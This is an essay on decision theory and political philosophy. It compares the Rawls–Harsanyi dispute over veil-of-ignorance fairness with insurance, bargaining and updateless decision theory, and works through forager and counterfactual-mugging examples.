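# Why Veil-of-Ignorance Fairness Resembles the Choices of One's Own Earlier Self

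## Choosing before you know your position

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment from moral and political philosophy in which people must choose the rules they will live under without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, healthy or ill, gifted or not. Because they do not know their own position, they cannot tilt the rules in their own favour, and they have a selfish reason to care how people in every position fare. The name comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. The broader idea of judging from no one's standpoint in particular is much older, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* traces it to David Hume's "judicious spectator" of 1739.

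In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) argues that people behind the veil would choose equal basic liberties for all, and then accept only those inequalities that benefit everyone, especially the worst-off. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) gives the chooser an equal chance of being each person in the society and concludes that the chooser would take the arrangement with the highest average utility. Harsanyi, an economist, had the idea before Rawls did. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2018) find that he sketched what economists now call the impartial observer theorem in a few lines of a 1953 paper.

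A more everyday example of choosing in ignorance is a farmer who insures against hail in spring, without knowing what the summer will bring. If no hail falls, the farmer would have saved money by not buying insurance, but buying it was still sensible in spring. Here the person who chooses is also the one who later gains or loses. The farmer in spring is the earlier self, and the prior choice is whatever that self would choose, or would bind itself to, before learning its position.

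The two problems look very much alike, which raises the questions of how far the likeness goes and whether the norms of fairness, insurance and reciprocity that people actually live by come close to what such a chooser would pick. The game theorist Ken Binmore, who has pressed the comparison harder than most, points out in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007) that people who agree to insure one another imagine themselves as one of their own possible future selves, lucky or unlucky, while people behind Rawls's veil have to imagine themselves as somebody else.

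### Two foragers and a coin

In Binmore's illustration, two foragers look for food separately, and each is lucky on some days and unlucky on others. To put numbers on this, suppose that each day a fair coin determines which of them finds 10 units of food, while the other finds none. Suppose too that eating x units gives a forager a utility of √x. The square root is a convenient way to make the first units matter most. The first five are worth 2.236, and the next five add only 0.926.

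If the foragers always split the food, each eats 5 units a day and gets a utility of √5, or 2.236. If they never split, each gets √10, or 3.162, on half the days and nothing on the other half, which averages 1.581. So before the coin falls, both prefer to split. Once it has fallen, the lucky one would do better to eat alone, because sharing lowers their utility from 3.162 to 2.236. The amount of food and the foragers' tastes are the same as before, and the only difference is that each forager now knows their position.

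Both arrangements give each forager an average of 5 units a day, so the foragers prefer splitting because they are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Their utility numbers show how risk-averse they are, because such numbers are built from preferences between gambles and sure outcomes. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the method with fruit. If you like bananas best and coconuts least, and would as soon have a strawberry for certain as a 50–50 chance of a banana or a coconut, then strawberries sit halfway up your scale. For the foragers, 2.5 units sits halfway up the scale between 0 and 10 units, since √2.5 is 1.581, half of √10. Each would therefore accept a guaranteed 2.5 units in place of a coin toss between 0 and 10, giving up half the food they would get on average to avoid the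 uncertainty.

The case for sharing depends on this assumption. If utility is x instead of √x, splitting and not splitting are both worth exactly 5, so the foragers gain nothing from a deal. And if a forager needs 8 units to survive the night, an even split kills both of them, so before the coin falls both would prefer not to share. Choosing in ignorance favours equality only when an extra unit does more for someone who has little than for someone who has a lot, which is probably true of food most of the time.

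### Policies, equilibria and bargains

Before the coin falls, the foragers choose between policies. A policy is a plan that covers every position a person might end up in, for example "if I am lucky I give away 5 units, and if I am unlucky I take what I am offered". Game theorists usually call this a "strategy". The table shows what a forager gets on an average day from each of two policies, depending on what the other forager does.

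| | The other shares when lucky | The other keeps when lucky |
|---|---|---|
| **I share when lucky** | 2.236 | 1.118 |
| **I keep when lucky** | 2.699 | 1.581 |

Each forager does better by keeping than by sharing, whatever the other does. If both keep, neither can gain by switching alone, so the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Both foragers would be better off if both shared, but that is not an equilibrium. This game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Many games have more than one equilibrium. In Binmore's simplest example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right.

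Every number in the table is an average taken before the coin falls, so the foragers are already choosing in ignorance, and a forager who picks only their own policy still picks keeping. Ignorance alone therefore does not produce sharing, which talk of veils tends to obscure. Sharing also requires a single rule for both foragers, so that they choose between only the top left and bottom right cells. Rawls's veil meets this requirement because the parties behind it choose principles that will govern everybody. Two real foragers need something else to tie one's conduct to the other's, such as an enforceable contract or the expectation of meeting again tomorrow. In updateless choice, which means acting on the policy that looked best before one's position was known, the tie can be a prediction. The 2018 essay *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* imagines a poor person who asks a rich one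 for money on the ground that, had their fortunes been reversed, the poor one would have given if and only if they predicted that the other would do the same.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, say 10 units of food, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about food will accept 1, because the alternative is 0, and a proposer who counts on this will offer 1 and keep 9. But it is also a Nash equilibrium for the responder to refuse anything below 5 and the proposer to offer exactly 5, so equilibrium alone does not favour the greedy outcome. If a coin toss assigns these positions and the players have the foragers' utilities, a custom of splitting 9 to 1 is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2 to each player before the toss, while a custom of splitting evenly is worth 2.236.

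*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) introduced the Nash bargaining solution, a formula for what two people should agree on. It picks the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains in utility over what each would have without a deal. Two people with square-root utilities who must divide 10 units or get nothing end up with 5 each. If one person's utility instead equals the amount received, that person gets 6.67 and the risk-averse one gets 3.33, so risk aversion reduces a person's share.

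The formula gives the foragers different answers before and after the coin toss. Beforehand, each can expect 1.581 without a deal, and the solution is an even split, which gains each of them 0.655. Afterwards, the lucky one already has 3.162 and no division of the day's food would improve on that, so there is nothing to bargain about. Whether fairness behind the veil agrees with the fairness of a reasonable bargain therefore depends on when the bargaining takes place.

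### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who notice the resemblance between choosing behind the veil and choosing as one's earlier self often conflate three claims: that the two choices have the same form, that evolved norms approximate what such choosers would pick, and that following those norms is rational or right.

In the forager example, replacing "a one-half chance that I will be lucky" with "a one-half chance that I will be the person who is lucky" leaves the arithmetic unchanged. Whether the two choices are therefore alike depends on what the relabelling leaves out. A forager really may go hungry tonight. Someone using Rawls's device, Binmore notes, knows who they are and has to pretend otherwise. Only one of the forager's two possible evenings will happen, whereas a society contains both rich and poor people, and someone is living each of those lives. The forager lacks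 only one fact, but Rawls's parties do not know their talents, their class or even what they value in life, and it is not obvious that a person stripped of all that resembles anyone's earlier self. Proofs can show exactly which assumptions are needed for a result in one setting to hold in the other. Observation can add very little, since no fieldwork could show that being unlucky is like being someone else.

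The claim about evolved norms, by contrast, is entirely empirical, and it could be false even if the two choices match perfectly on paper. Binmore makes a strong version of the claim, that all the fairness norms people use in daily life share a deep structure, which Rawls's device captures. Several kinds of evidence bear on this, but none is enough alone. Evolutionary models can show that selection or imitation could produce such norms, but not that they did. Animals and genes are useful because they don't reason about fairness, so any arrangement among them that looks like a prior choice must have some other cause. Fieldwork records who gives food to whom. Experiments can put people behind a real veil, with money at stake, and record what they choose. Training AI agents to bargain from scratch tests whether fair division appears without human upbringing.

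All of this evidence is hard to interpret because an even split has many possible causes. Foragers might share meat because it insures them, because they are related, or because the neighbours will punish anyone who doesn't. The pattern of sharing is therefore more telling. If sharing is insurance, it should be common where different people are lucky from day to day and weaker where the same person is always lucky.

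That leaves the claim that one ought to follow such norms, which could mean that following them is rational or that it is right. The lucky forager can agree that splitting was the better rule this morning, see that all the neighbours split, and still ask for a reason to hand over 5 units tonight. One possible answer is that it is prudent. Marcus Arvan argues in *Derivation of Morality from Prudence* that because the present self cannot know which future will occur, it is rational for one's present and future selves to make and keep a contract with each other. The other answer is moral, and it faces an old objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Ronald Dworkin, that an agreement nobody made cannot bind anybody. The reply on Rawls's behalf is that the imagined agreement is meant to help people work out what their own convictions about justice already commit them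 to, not to create duties. That seems a fair defence of Rawls, but it will not persuade a forager who lacks those convictions.

Empirical evidence plays only a small part in this dispute. It can show whether people who keep such bargains do better over a lifetime, which matters to the claim about prudence, but not whether anyone has a duty to keep them. The writers divide along the same lines. Rawls calls the original position "purely hypothetical" and does not base his argument on how norms arose. Harsanyi analyzes what makes a preference moral, also without an evolutionary account. Binmore does give an evolutionary account, calls his theory descriptive, and says that neither he nor anyone else has a source of moral authority.

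## Harsanyi's impartial observer and the dispute with Rawls

The example of the two foragers cannot settle the disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi, because an even split maximizes both average utility and the position of the worse-off forager. Where they differ is easier to see from Harsanyi's full argument, which he sketched in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953) and developed in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

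Harsanyi starts by distinguishing personal preferences from moral ones. Someone who prefers capitalism because they are rich under it and would be a minor official under socialism is expressing a personal preference. For Harsanyi, the same person expresses a moral preference when they compare the two systems as if they had an equal chance of being in anyone's position. The theorem describes what such an impartial observer would prefer.

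Suppose a society has n members, and let X be some arrangement for it, such as a tax system. For the observer, choosing X is like taking a lottery ticket with n equally likely prizes: being Ann under X, being Bob under X, and so on. Harsanyi assumes that the observer obeys expected utility theory, so the value of the ticket is the average value of its prizes:

V(X) = (1/n) [v(X, Ann) + v(X, Bob) + …]

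Up to this point, the observer could still value Ann's life by the observer's own tastes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call the assumption that prevents this the "Principle of Acceptance". Under this principle, an observer in Ann's place ranks every gamble exactly as Ann does. Harsanyi gives the example of a dormitory whose students are to get a diet rich in fish. Anyone judging this policy must base the judgment on whether the students like fish.

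Two utility scales that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero point and their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. So the observer's value for being Ann under X must equal a × u(X) + b, where u is Ann's own utility and a is positive. Bob has his own a and b. The b terms are the same under every arrangement, so they cancel when the observer compares one arrangement with another. If we then measure each person's utility in units that absorb the a, what remains is

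W(X) = (1/n) Σ uᵢ(X)

This is the average utility of the society's members. If the population is fixed, the arrangement with the highest average also has the highest total.

The economist William Vickrey had published a version of this in 1945. As Hammond explains in *Extending the Original Position* (2013), Vickrey's chooser has an equal chance of ending up in each person's objective circumstances, such as income and education, and values them all with the chooser's own utility function. This works well enough for income, but less well for Hammond's example of a cricket enthusiast and a baseball fanatic who must decide which match to attend together. To choose fairly between them, the observer has to imagine sitting through baseball as someone who loves cricket. Harsanyi's observer therefore takes on each person's tastes as well as their circumstances.

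### The same sum without a veil

The 1955 paper also contains the aggregation theorem, which involves no veil and no observer. The theorem assumes that each person's evaluation of risky prospects, and the moral evaluation of them, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and morally better if it is also better for someone. It follows that moral value is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

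Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a simple proof using coin tosses. Ann wants an apple and Bob wants a strawberry, but each may get a coconut instead, which neither wants. One toss gives either both of them their fruit or both a coconut. Another gives one of them their fruit and the other a coconut. Ann has a 50% chance of an apple either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry, so the tosses are equally good for each and therefore equally good morally. If we set the moral value of two coconuts at zero, half the value of pleasing both must equal half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone. Doubling both sides shows that the value of pleasing both is the sum of the values of pleasing each alone.

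Somebody who minds inequality may object that it is better for Ann and Bob to win or lose together than for one to win while the other loses, even though each has the same chances either way. Some philosophers reject the second premise for risky prospects but keep it for outcomes that are certain. The theorem also leaves open how much weight each person gets, and making the weights equal requires a further assumption of impartiality. Still, a utilitarian who finds it absurd to imagine being somebody else can reach the sum of utilities through the theorem, so Harsanyi's conclusion does not depend wholly on the veil.

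### Where maximin parts from the average

Suppose society A gives its two members 9 and 16 units of food, and society B gives them 4 and 49. The maximin rule picks A, because the worse-off member gets 9 units there and only 4 in B. With the foragers' square-root utility, A averages (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 and B averages (2 + 7)/2 = 4.5, so Harsanyi's observer picks B. That choice depends on the shape of the utility function. The table lists, for several functions, the sure amount of food that the observer would accept in place of an even chance of being either member.

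| Utility of x units | Sure amount worth as much as A | Sure amount worth as much as B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 12.50 | 26.50 | B |
| √x | 12.25 | 20.25 | B |
| log x | 12.00 | 14.00 | B |
| −1/x | 11.52 | 7.40 | A |
| −1/x¹⁰ | 9.64 | 4.29 | A |
| Maximin | 9 | 4 | A |

The observer is more risk-averse further down the table. A utility of −1/x is always negative, but it rises with x and flattens out quickly. Going from 4 units to 9 adds 0.139, while going from 16 to 49 adds only 0.042. As the power of x in the denominator increases, the sure amounts fall towards 9 and 4, the smallest holdings in the two societies. The average-utility rule therefore approaches maximin as risk aversion grows without bound.

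Maximin, the limit of increasing caution, ignores how likely the worst outcome is, while a very cautious observer still takes that into account. Suppose society B has a hundred members, of whom one gets 4 units and ninety-nine get 49, while half of A's members get 9 and half get 16. An observer with utility −1/x now switches to B, which averages −0.023 against −0.087 for A. Maximin still picks A, and would do so even if only one person in a billion got 4 units in B. Laboratory experiments can test which row comes closest to how real people choose.

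### Rawls's refusal of probabilities

Rawls argued for maximin because the parties have no probabilities to work with, not because he supposed they were timid. *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness* (Chung, 2022) quotes him as saying that the veil "excludes all knowledge of likelihoods", so the parties "have no basis for probability calculations". He recommended maximin for a particular situation rather than for decisions in general. The chooser lacks probabilities, can secure an acceptable minimum, cares little for gains above it, and has other options that could lead to outcomes nobody could accept. He believed utilitarianism might lead to such outcomes, because it could permit serious losses of liberty for some people if others gained enough. He added that a cautious choice would be easier to justify to one's descendants.

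Harsanyi's 1975 reply begins with an everyday choice between two jobs. You live in New York and can take either a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires you to fly out tomorrow. The plane might crash. Under maximin, you must take the dull job however small that risk is, and by the same reasoning you could never cross a street. Harsanyi then disputes the claim that the parties can do without probabilities. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Choosing the first amounts to treating a win as at least 50% likely, and choosing the second amounts to treating it as at most 50% likely. In Harsanyi's view, a person who uses maximin also relies on probabilities implicitly, by behaving as if the worst outcome were nearly certain. He adds that all the descendants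 except the worst-off could complain that their ancestor had given one person's interests undue priority.

The example of the bets is less decisive than it looks. Many people would rather bet on a fair coin than on either side of an election they know nothing about, and no single probability that one side wins explains that preference. If that side has at least a 50% chance, betting on it is no worse than betting on the coin, and if it has less, betting against it is better. Chung reports that the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson arrives at a kind of egalitarianism by giving the parties this dislike of unknown chances. So there are positions between Harsanyi's equal probabilities and maximin, and Harsanyi was too quick to suppose that anyone who gives up equal probabilities must accept something like maximin.

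Harsanyi's medical example seems to me harder to answer. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. Giving priority to the worst-off means treating the cancer patient. Rawls answered in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's institutions, not doctors. Harsanyi pointed out that a country allocating its medical staff faces the same choice with several hundred thousand patients.

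Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the disagreement to the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom implies that if you prefer A to B and B to C, some risk of C is small enough to be worth taking to get A instead of B. A follower of Rawls could deny this where basic liberties are at stake, and hold that no sum of money justifies any risk of slavery. Daskal thinks this might support part of Rawls's principle of equal liberties but does not justify giving economic priority to the worst-off. That seems right, because being slightly poorer is not comparable to being enslaved.

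Harsanyi conceded that the two theories would recommend much the same policies in most situations. But their dispute over probabilities matters a good deal to the comparison with an earlier self. A forager can learn from past days, and a farmer from past summers. Rawls deliberately denies his parties any such record, so Harsanyi's observer is more like an earlier self. Binmore nonetheless ends up closer to Rawls, for reasons related to enforcement.

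### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Rawls also objected that utilities derived from gambles reflect people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that these attitudes reveal how much things matter to people. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, the natural explanation is that they want the large sum very badly and hardly mind losing the small one.

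Daskal traces the more technical form of this objection, which John Weymark developed in 1991, to a 1976 paper by the economist Amartya Sen. For example, the foragers value a guaranteed 2.5 units as much as a coin toss between 0 and 10. This could be because 2.5 units does a forager half as much good as 10, or because it does a quarter as much good and the forager dislikes taking risks with their own welfare. The forager's choices and utility numbers would be the same in both cases.

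The moral conclusions would differ, though. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suppose that utility is the square root of well-being, and compare two people who each have a well-being of 5 with one person at 10 and another at 0. Total well-being is the same, but the sum of utilities is higher in the equal case. Every step of Harsanyi's proof still holds, but the resulting rule is prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being counts for more when it goes to someone worse off.

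To close the gap, a utilitarian can adopt Bernoulli's hypothesis, that a prospect is better for a person exactly when its expected well-being is higher. This does not seem very plausible at first, because it implies that an even chance of doubling your well-being or losing all of it is just as good as keeping what you have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk argue for it indirectly. Harsanyi's premises, together with impartiality, require a single correct attitude to risks in well-being for everybody, and neutrality is the natural candidate because it is symmetrical. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1999) argues that utility derived from gambles and utility as welfare are the same thing, apart from an arbitrary zero point. The philosopher John Broome suggests that well-being may have no definite quantity until we choose a way to measure it, in which case we can use gambles to measure it. But other measures,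 such as how many years in one state of health are worth one year in another, may give different results.

Sen's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that the theorem alone proves utilitarianism. It leaves intact the claim that we should be as averse to inequality in well-being between lives as we should be to risk in well-being within one life. That is a large part of what people mean when they say that fairness resembles prudence, and it holds whether or not utilitarianism is true.

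### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The scale chosen for each person's utility, which absorbs the a, can decide the outcome. Suppose Ann has 9 units in society A and 4 in society B, while Bob has 16 and 49. With square-root utilities, B wins by 9 to 7 in total. If Ann's utilities are multiplied by 4, society A scores 12 + 4 = 16 and society B scores 8 + 7 = 15, so A wins. Any multiplier above 3 reverses the choice. Ann's behaviour cannot reveal the right multiplier, because her preferences among gambles are the same whatever it is. Hammond credits Prasanta Pattanaik with raising this problem in 1968, and notes that sufficiently extreme multipliers make one member of society a dictator.

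Harsanyi answers that the same basic psychological laws govern everyone. If I had your biological inheritance and your life history, I would presumably have your utility function too, so comparing your utility with mine amounts to comparing two conditions that I might be in. He admits that we often lack the knowledge to do this well, but notes that we do it whenever we decide which friend would enjoy a present more. I find this a persuasive defence of making comparisons at all, but it does not supply the multiplier.

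Hammond proposes letting the observer choose among different chances of being different people. Suppose an observer is indifferent between being Ann with 9 units for certain and tossing a coin to be Bob with either 4 or 49. On Bob's scale, being Bob with 4 is worth 2 and being Bob with 49 is worth 7, so being Ann with 9 is worth 4.5. One more comparison of this kind fixes the rest of Ann's scale. This makes the sum definite for one observer, but another observer might choose differently, and Hammond regards Harsanyi's claim that all observers would agree as unfounded.

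The observer may also be unable to imagine leading some lives. Adler (2014), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*, points out that a person may have traits relevant to their welfare that the observer could not acquire without becoming someone else. The forager who weighs a lucky evening against an unlucky one does not face this problem.

### Fair chances

The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine that Ann and Bob need equally. We could give it to Ann or toss a coin for it. The observer, who has an even chance of being either patient, has a 50% chance of getting the dose either way, so W is the same. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Bob a fair chance. And if Ann would benefit even slightly more than Bob, maximizing W means giving her the dose and leaving Bob no chance.

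Diamond argues against the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom implies that if giving the dose to Ann and giving it to Bob are equally good, any lottery between the two is exactly as good as either. A defender of the axiom can reply that once the coin lands in Ann's favour, we are about to give her the dose, just as if there had been no toss, so someone who values tossing should apparently toss again. Diamond's supporters can answer that Bob has now had his chance, and that this makes a difference.

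Broome responds by building that difference into the outcomes. For Bob, going without because nobody considered him is then a worse outcome than going without after losing a fair toss. W now ranks the toss higher, and no axiom has to be dropped. But the theorem becomes less informative, because we need to know what is unfair before we can say what the observer would choose.

Harsanyi's defenders can also say that the observer has already been through a lottery that determined who they would be. But that lottery is imaginary, unlike the foragers' coin, and Bob never took part in it. Reproduction is close to a real lottery for genes, and Harsanyi's theorem has an analogue there.

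### Risk-weighted choice behind the veil

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Lara Buchak (2017) looks for a position between Harsanyi and Rawls. She keeps the equal chances but replaces expected utility with a rule that gives more weight to bad outcomes. One way to calculate expected utility is to start from the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of getting at least that much. Buchak first passes that chance through a risk function r, which reflects how much the chooser cares about chances of doing better than the minimum. A cautious chooser might use r(p) = p², which turns a 50% chance into a weight of 0.25.

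With square-root utilities, society A then scores 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25, and society B scores 2 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.25, so they tie. Anyone who gives a 50% chance a weight below 0.25 will pick A, and a chooser whose r is zero for every chance short of certainty follows maximin. So extreme caution can lead to maximin even when utility curves only gently.

Buchak argues that when we choose for others without knowing their attitudes to risk, we should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. Her account counts everyone's interests but gives more weight to those of the relatively worse-off. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance*, objects that this method can override what everyone wants. For example, using the same risk function, suppose Ann can choose between a utility of 3 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 10, and Bob between 103 for certain and an even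 chance of 100 or 110. Ann values her gamble at 2.5 and Bob values his at 102.5, so both prefer certainty. Behind the veil, however, certainty for both scores 28 and the two gambles score 28.75. A rule adopted out of caution would then expose both of them to a risk that neither wants, which I take to be a serious problem for a view that starts from individual preferences.

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, challenges the assumption of equal chances instead. To calculate their odds of being rich or poor under a principle, the parties must know how many people would end up in each class if a society adopted it. Under average utilitarianism, those numbers depend on which jobs people would take at which wages, and on how much they enjoy leisure or envy their neighbours. Weithman conjectures that nobody could know all this in advance, but admits he cannot prove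 it.

Buchak had anticipated the point in a 2023 article. She imagined that we discovered laws of human behaviour by which a certain arrangement always puts 60% of people in the upper class and 20% in each of the other two classes. Knowing this would not tempt anyone to favour themselves, she argued, so there would be no reason to hide it from the parties. Weithman replies that impartiality is not the veil's only purpose. Class sizes depend on a society's technology, culture and labour markets, some of which may themselves be unjust, and principles that take those facts as given cannot be used to criticize them. Rawls also wanted principles that apply to people simply as free and equal persons, whatever society they live in.

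This fits Moehler's (2018) view in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the disagreement is more about moral ideals than about decision theory. It also means that Weithman's argument has little force for someone who wants the veil only to remove bias. He limits the argument to a society's basic institutions, and allows that people deciding how to distribute scarce medicines may well need local facts. Foragers deciding how to share food need them too, because a sensible sharing rule has to take into account how often each forager comes home with nothing.

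## When the earlier self is one's own

By evening, the lucky forager has 10 units of food and remembers wanting, that morning, to split whatever the two of them found. This outcome is no surprise, since one of them had to be lucky, and the policy "if I am lucky I give away 5 units" covers it. Yet the forager would now be better off keeping the food.

Most plans hold up better when the expected news arrives. If you plan to carry an umbrella on wet days and leave it at home on dry ones, the sight of rain gives you no reason to think again. What you do in the rain makes no difference to how you fare in the sun, so the value of the plan is a sum with a separate term for each kind of weather:

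P(rain) × u(what you do in rain) + P(sun) × u(what you do in sun)

You get the largest sum by making each term as large as possible, which is also what you would do if you decided after seeing the weather. The foragers' agreement can't be maximized term by term, because what a forager eats on an unlucky day depends on what they would do on a lucky one. The partner gives only to someone who would give in return. Giving away 5 units is worth it for a meal on an unlucky day, but by evening the lucky forager knows that today was not unlucky. Someone in this position is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that they would like to commit to one act in advance but prefer a different one when the time comes.

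### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, reduces the problem to one person. Omega, an honest being that can predict anyone's decisions, tells you that it tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You had never heard of the arrangement before, and you will never meet Omega again.

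Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. After you lose the toss, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. Nesov points out that anyone who knew of the deal in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they refused Omega, and would then have an ordinary reason to pay. But here you learn of the deal too late to sign one. A farmer who insures against hail pays the premium in spring. Omega is like an insurer who first turns up in autumn, after a summer without hail, and asks for the premium because, if it had hailed, the insurer would have covered the damage of anyone willing to pay now.

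The same problem arises without a being that has supernatural foresight, as in a card game that *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoffs make it best for him to be honest. If Alice draws a low card and shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But Bob reasons well about Alice, so if she is someone who shows low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high. She then loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, which averages 50 cents a game. If she never shows her card, p is always ½ and she loses 25 cents every time. Before the draw she would like to commit to never showing her card, but once she holds a low card she would rather show it. A press office follows Alice's better policy when it answers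 every rumour, true or false, with "no comment".

Defenders of paying sometimes use a symmetrical version of Nesov's problem. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and then pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid if the coin had landed the other way. A person who pays ends up $9,900 ahead on heads and on tails, and a person who ignores the side that didn't come up gets nothing on either. So it can't be a sound general rule to disregard what one would have done had things gone differently. But the payer in this version actually receives money, so it is consistent to pay here and refuse in the original.

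### Theories that keep to the plan

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), posted five months after Nesov's problem, set out what became updateless decision theory. Dai imagines an AI whose decisions come from a program, S, which takes in everything the AI remembers and observes and returns an act. The rest of the world is a larger program that runs S at various points. Omega's prediction also depends on S, because Omega predicts the AI by working out what S would return. The AI should therefore choose its output by considering everything that depends on that output, including the prediction.

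In Dai's version of the mugging, the AI starts with $100. If S returns "pay", the AI ends with $0 on the losing side of the coin and $10,100 on the winning side, an average of $5,050. If S returns "refuse", the AI ends with $100 either way. So the AI pays, even though it has seen the coin land on the losing side. It never lowers the probability of the winning side to zero, which is why the theory is called updateless.

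An updateless agent still uses evidence. In Dai's second example, an AI watches someone draw balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls, and before each draw it must give the probability that the ball will be red. The best policy is to give the share of red balls among those still in the urn, as ordinary updating would. Each prediction affects only its own score, as in the umbrella example. Updateless and ordinary decision-making give different answers only when an act in one situation affects what happens in another.

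Dai later changed the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy at once. Suppose you see a coin land and may then ask for $10 or $20, but you get nothing if you would have asked for a different amount had it landed on the other side. If you would ask for $10 on tails, your best choice on heads is also $10, so someone who decides each case separately can get stuck at $10, while someone who compares whole policies asks for $20 on both sides.

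Demski and Garrabrant put the theory in terms of time, saying the agent should do "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do". They note that this works only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, whereas real agents keep thinking of new possibilities. Two foragers can easily foresee good and bad days, but it is less clear what either would have wanted if one of them invents farming.

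Philosophers had already discussed similar problems under the heading of binding oneself. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) notes that the ability to bind oneself can mean having an extra option, such as signing a contract, or having enough willpower to always carry out one's plans. One of his examples is a puzzle by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan offers Eve an apple cut into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1 unit. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece leaves her slightly better off, so she takes them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every one.

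Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that Eve's reasoning is sound and that her only problem is having no way to bind herself. On that view, the lucky forager who keeps the food also reasons correctly, and the foragers' only problem is that they have no contract. Meacham thinks this is too lenient on the standard theory. He proposes "cohesive" decision theory, under which people should act as they would have bound themselves to act, whether or not they had the chance to bind themselves.

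Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of resolute choice is closer to Meacham's second meaning. A resolute chooser picks the best plan and then carries it out because it was the plan. McClennen contrasts this with sophisticated choice, in which people foresee that they will abandon certain plans and settle for the best one they expect to keep. Two sophisticated foragers who foresee that the lucky one will keep the food average a utility of 1.581 each, while two resolute foragers who can rely on each other get 2.236. Resolute foragers don't need anyone to enforce the split, whereas sophisticated foragers would each give up as much as 2.5 of their 5 units a day to hire someone who could.

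But resolute choice requires a plan that somebody actually made. The foragers made one if they talked in the morning, but the person facing Omega never did. Dai and Meacham would have that person pay anyway, because he or she would have committed to paying if asked. This hypothetical commitment resembles the imagined agreement behind Rawls's veil, and Dworkin's objection that an agreement nobody made cannot bind anybody applies to both.

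Updateless theorists can answer that their theory is more stable. Someone who keeps wishing they had bound themselves has a reason to change how they make decisions, while someone who already acts on the earlier self's policy has less reason to. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch conditions under which agents using several versions of updateless theory would keep their own properties over time. This stability is a good reason to adopt such a policy before the coin falls, but it does not give the lucky forager who never adopted one a reason to start tonight.

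### From the mugger to the beggar

The poor person's plea in *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* comes from Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), on his blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander gives Omega's part to God, who asks for $5 and would have paid $1,000,000. He then has God decide which of two people will be rich and which poor, and the poor one claims to have resolved beforehand to give if the other would. Alexander suggests that people who would pay God might also agree to this, and "then you're most of the way to morality".

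He published the essay on April Fools' Day and admits to glossing over some complications, such as whether the poor person can really predict the rich one's thoughts, and whether they made the resolution before they knew they were poor. The foragers' numbers show how much depends on the answers.

The two cases also differ in a way that Alexander does not mention. Omega offers odds of 100 to 1, so paying is a good policy even for someone who is indifferent to risk. Between two people, the recipient gets only what the giver gives up, so the poor person's deal is worth something in advance only because food matters more to the hungry. When the lucky forager hands over 5 units, they lose 0.926 in utility and their partner gains 2.236.

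Suppose one forager shares and the partner never does. The sharer gets √5 on lucky days and nothing on unlucky ones, for an average of 1.118, whereas not sharing would average 1.581. So a forager's earlier self would not want to become someone who gives unconditionally, and would want to share only if something links its conduct to the partner's. The poor person in Alexander's story relies on prediction for that link.

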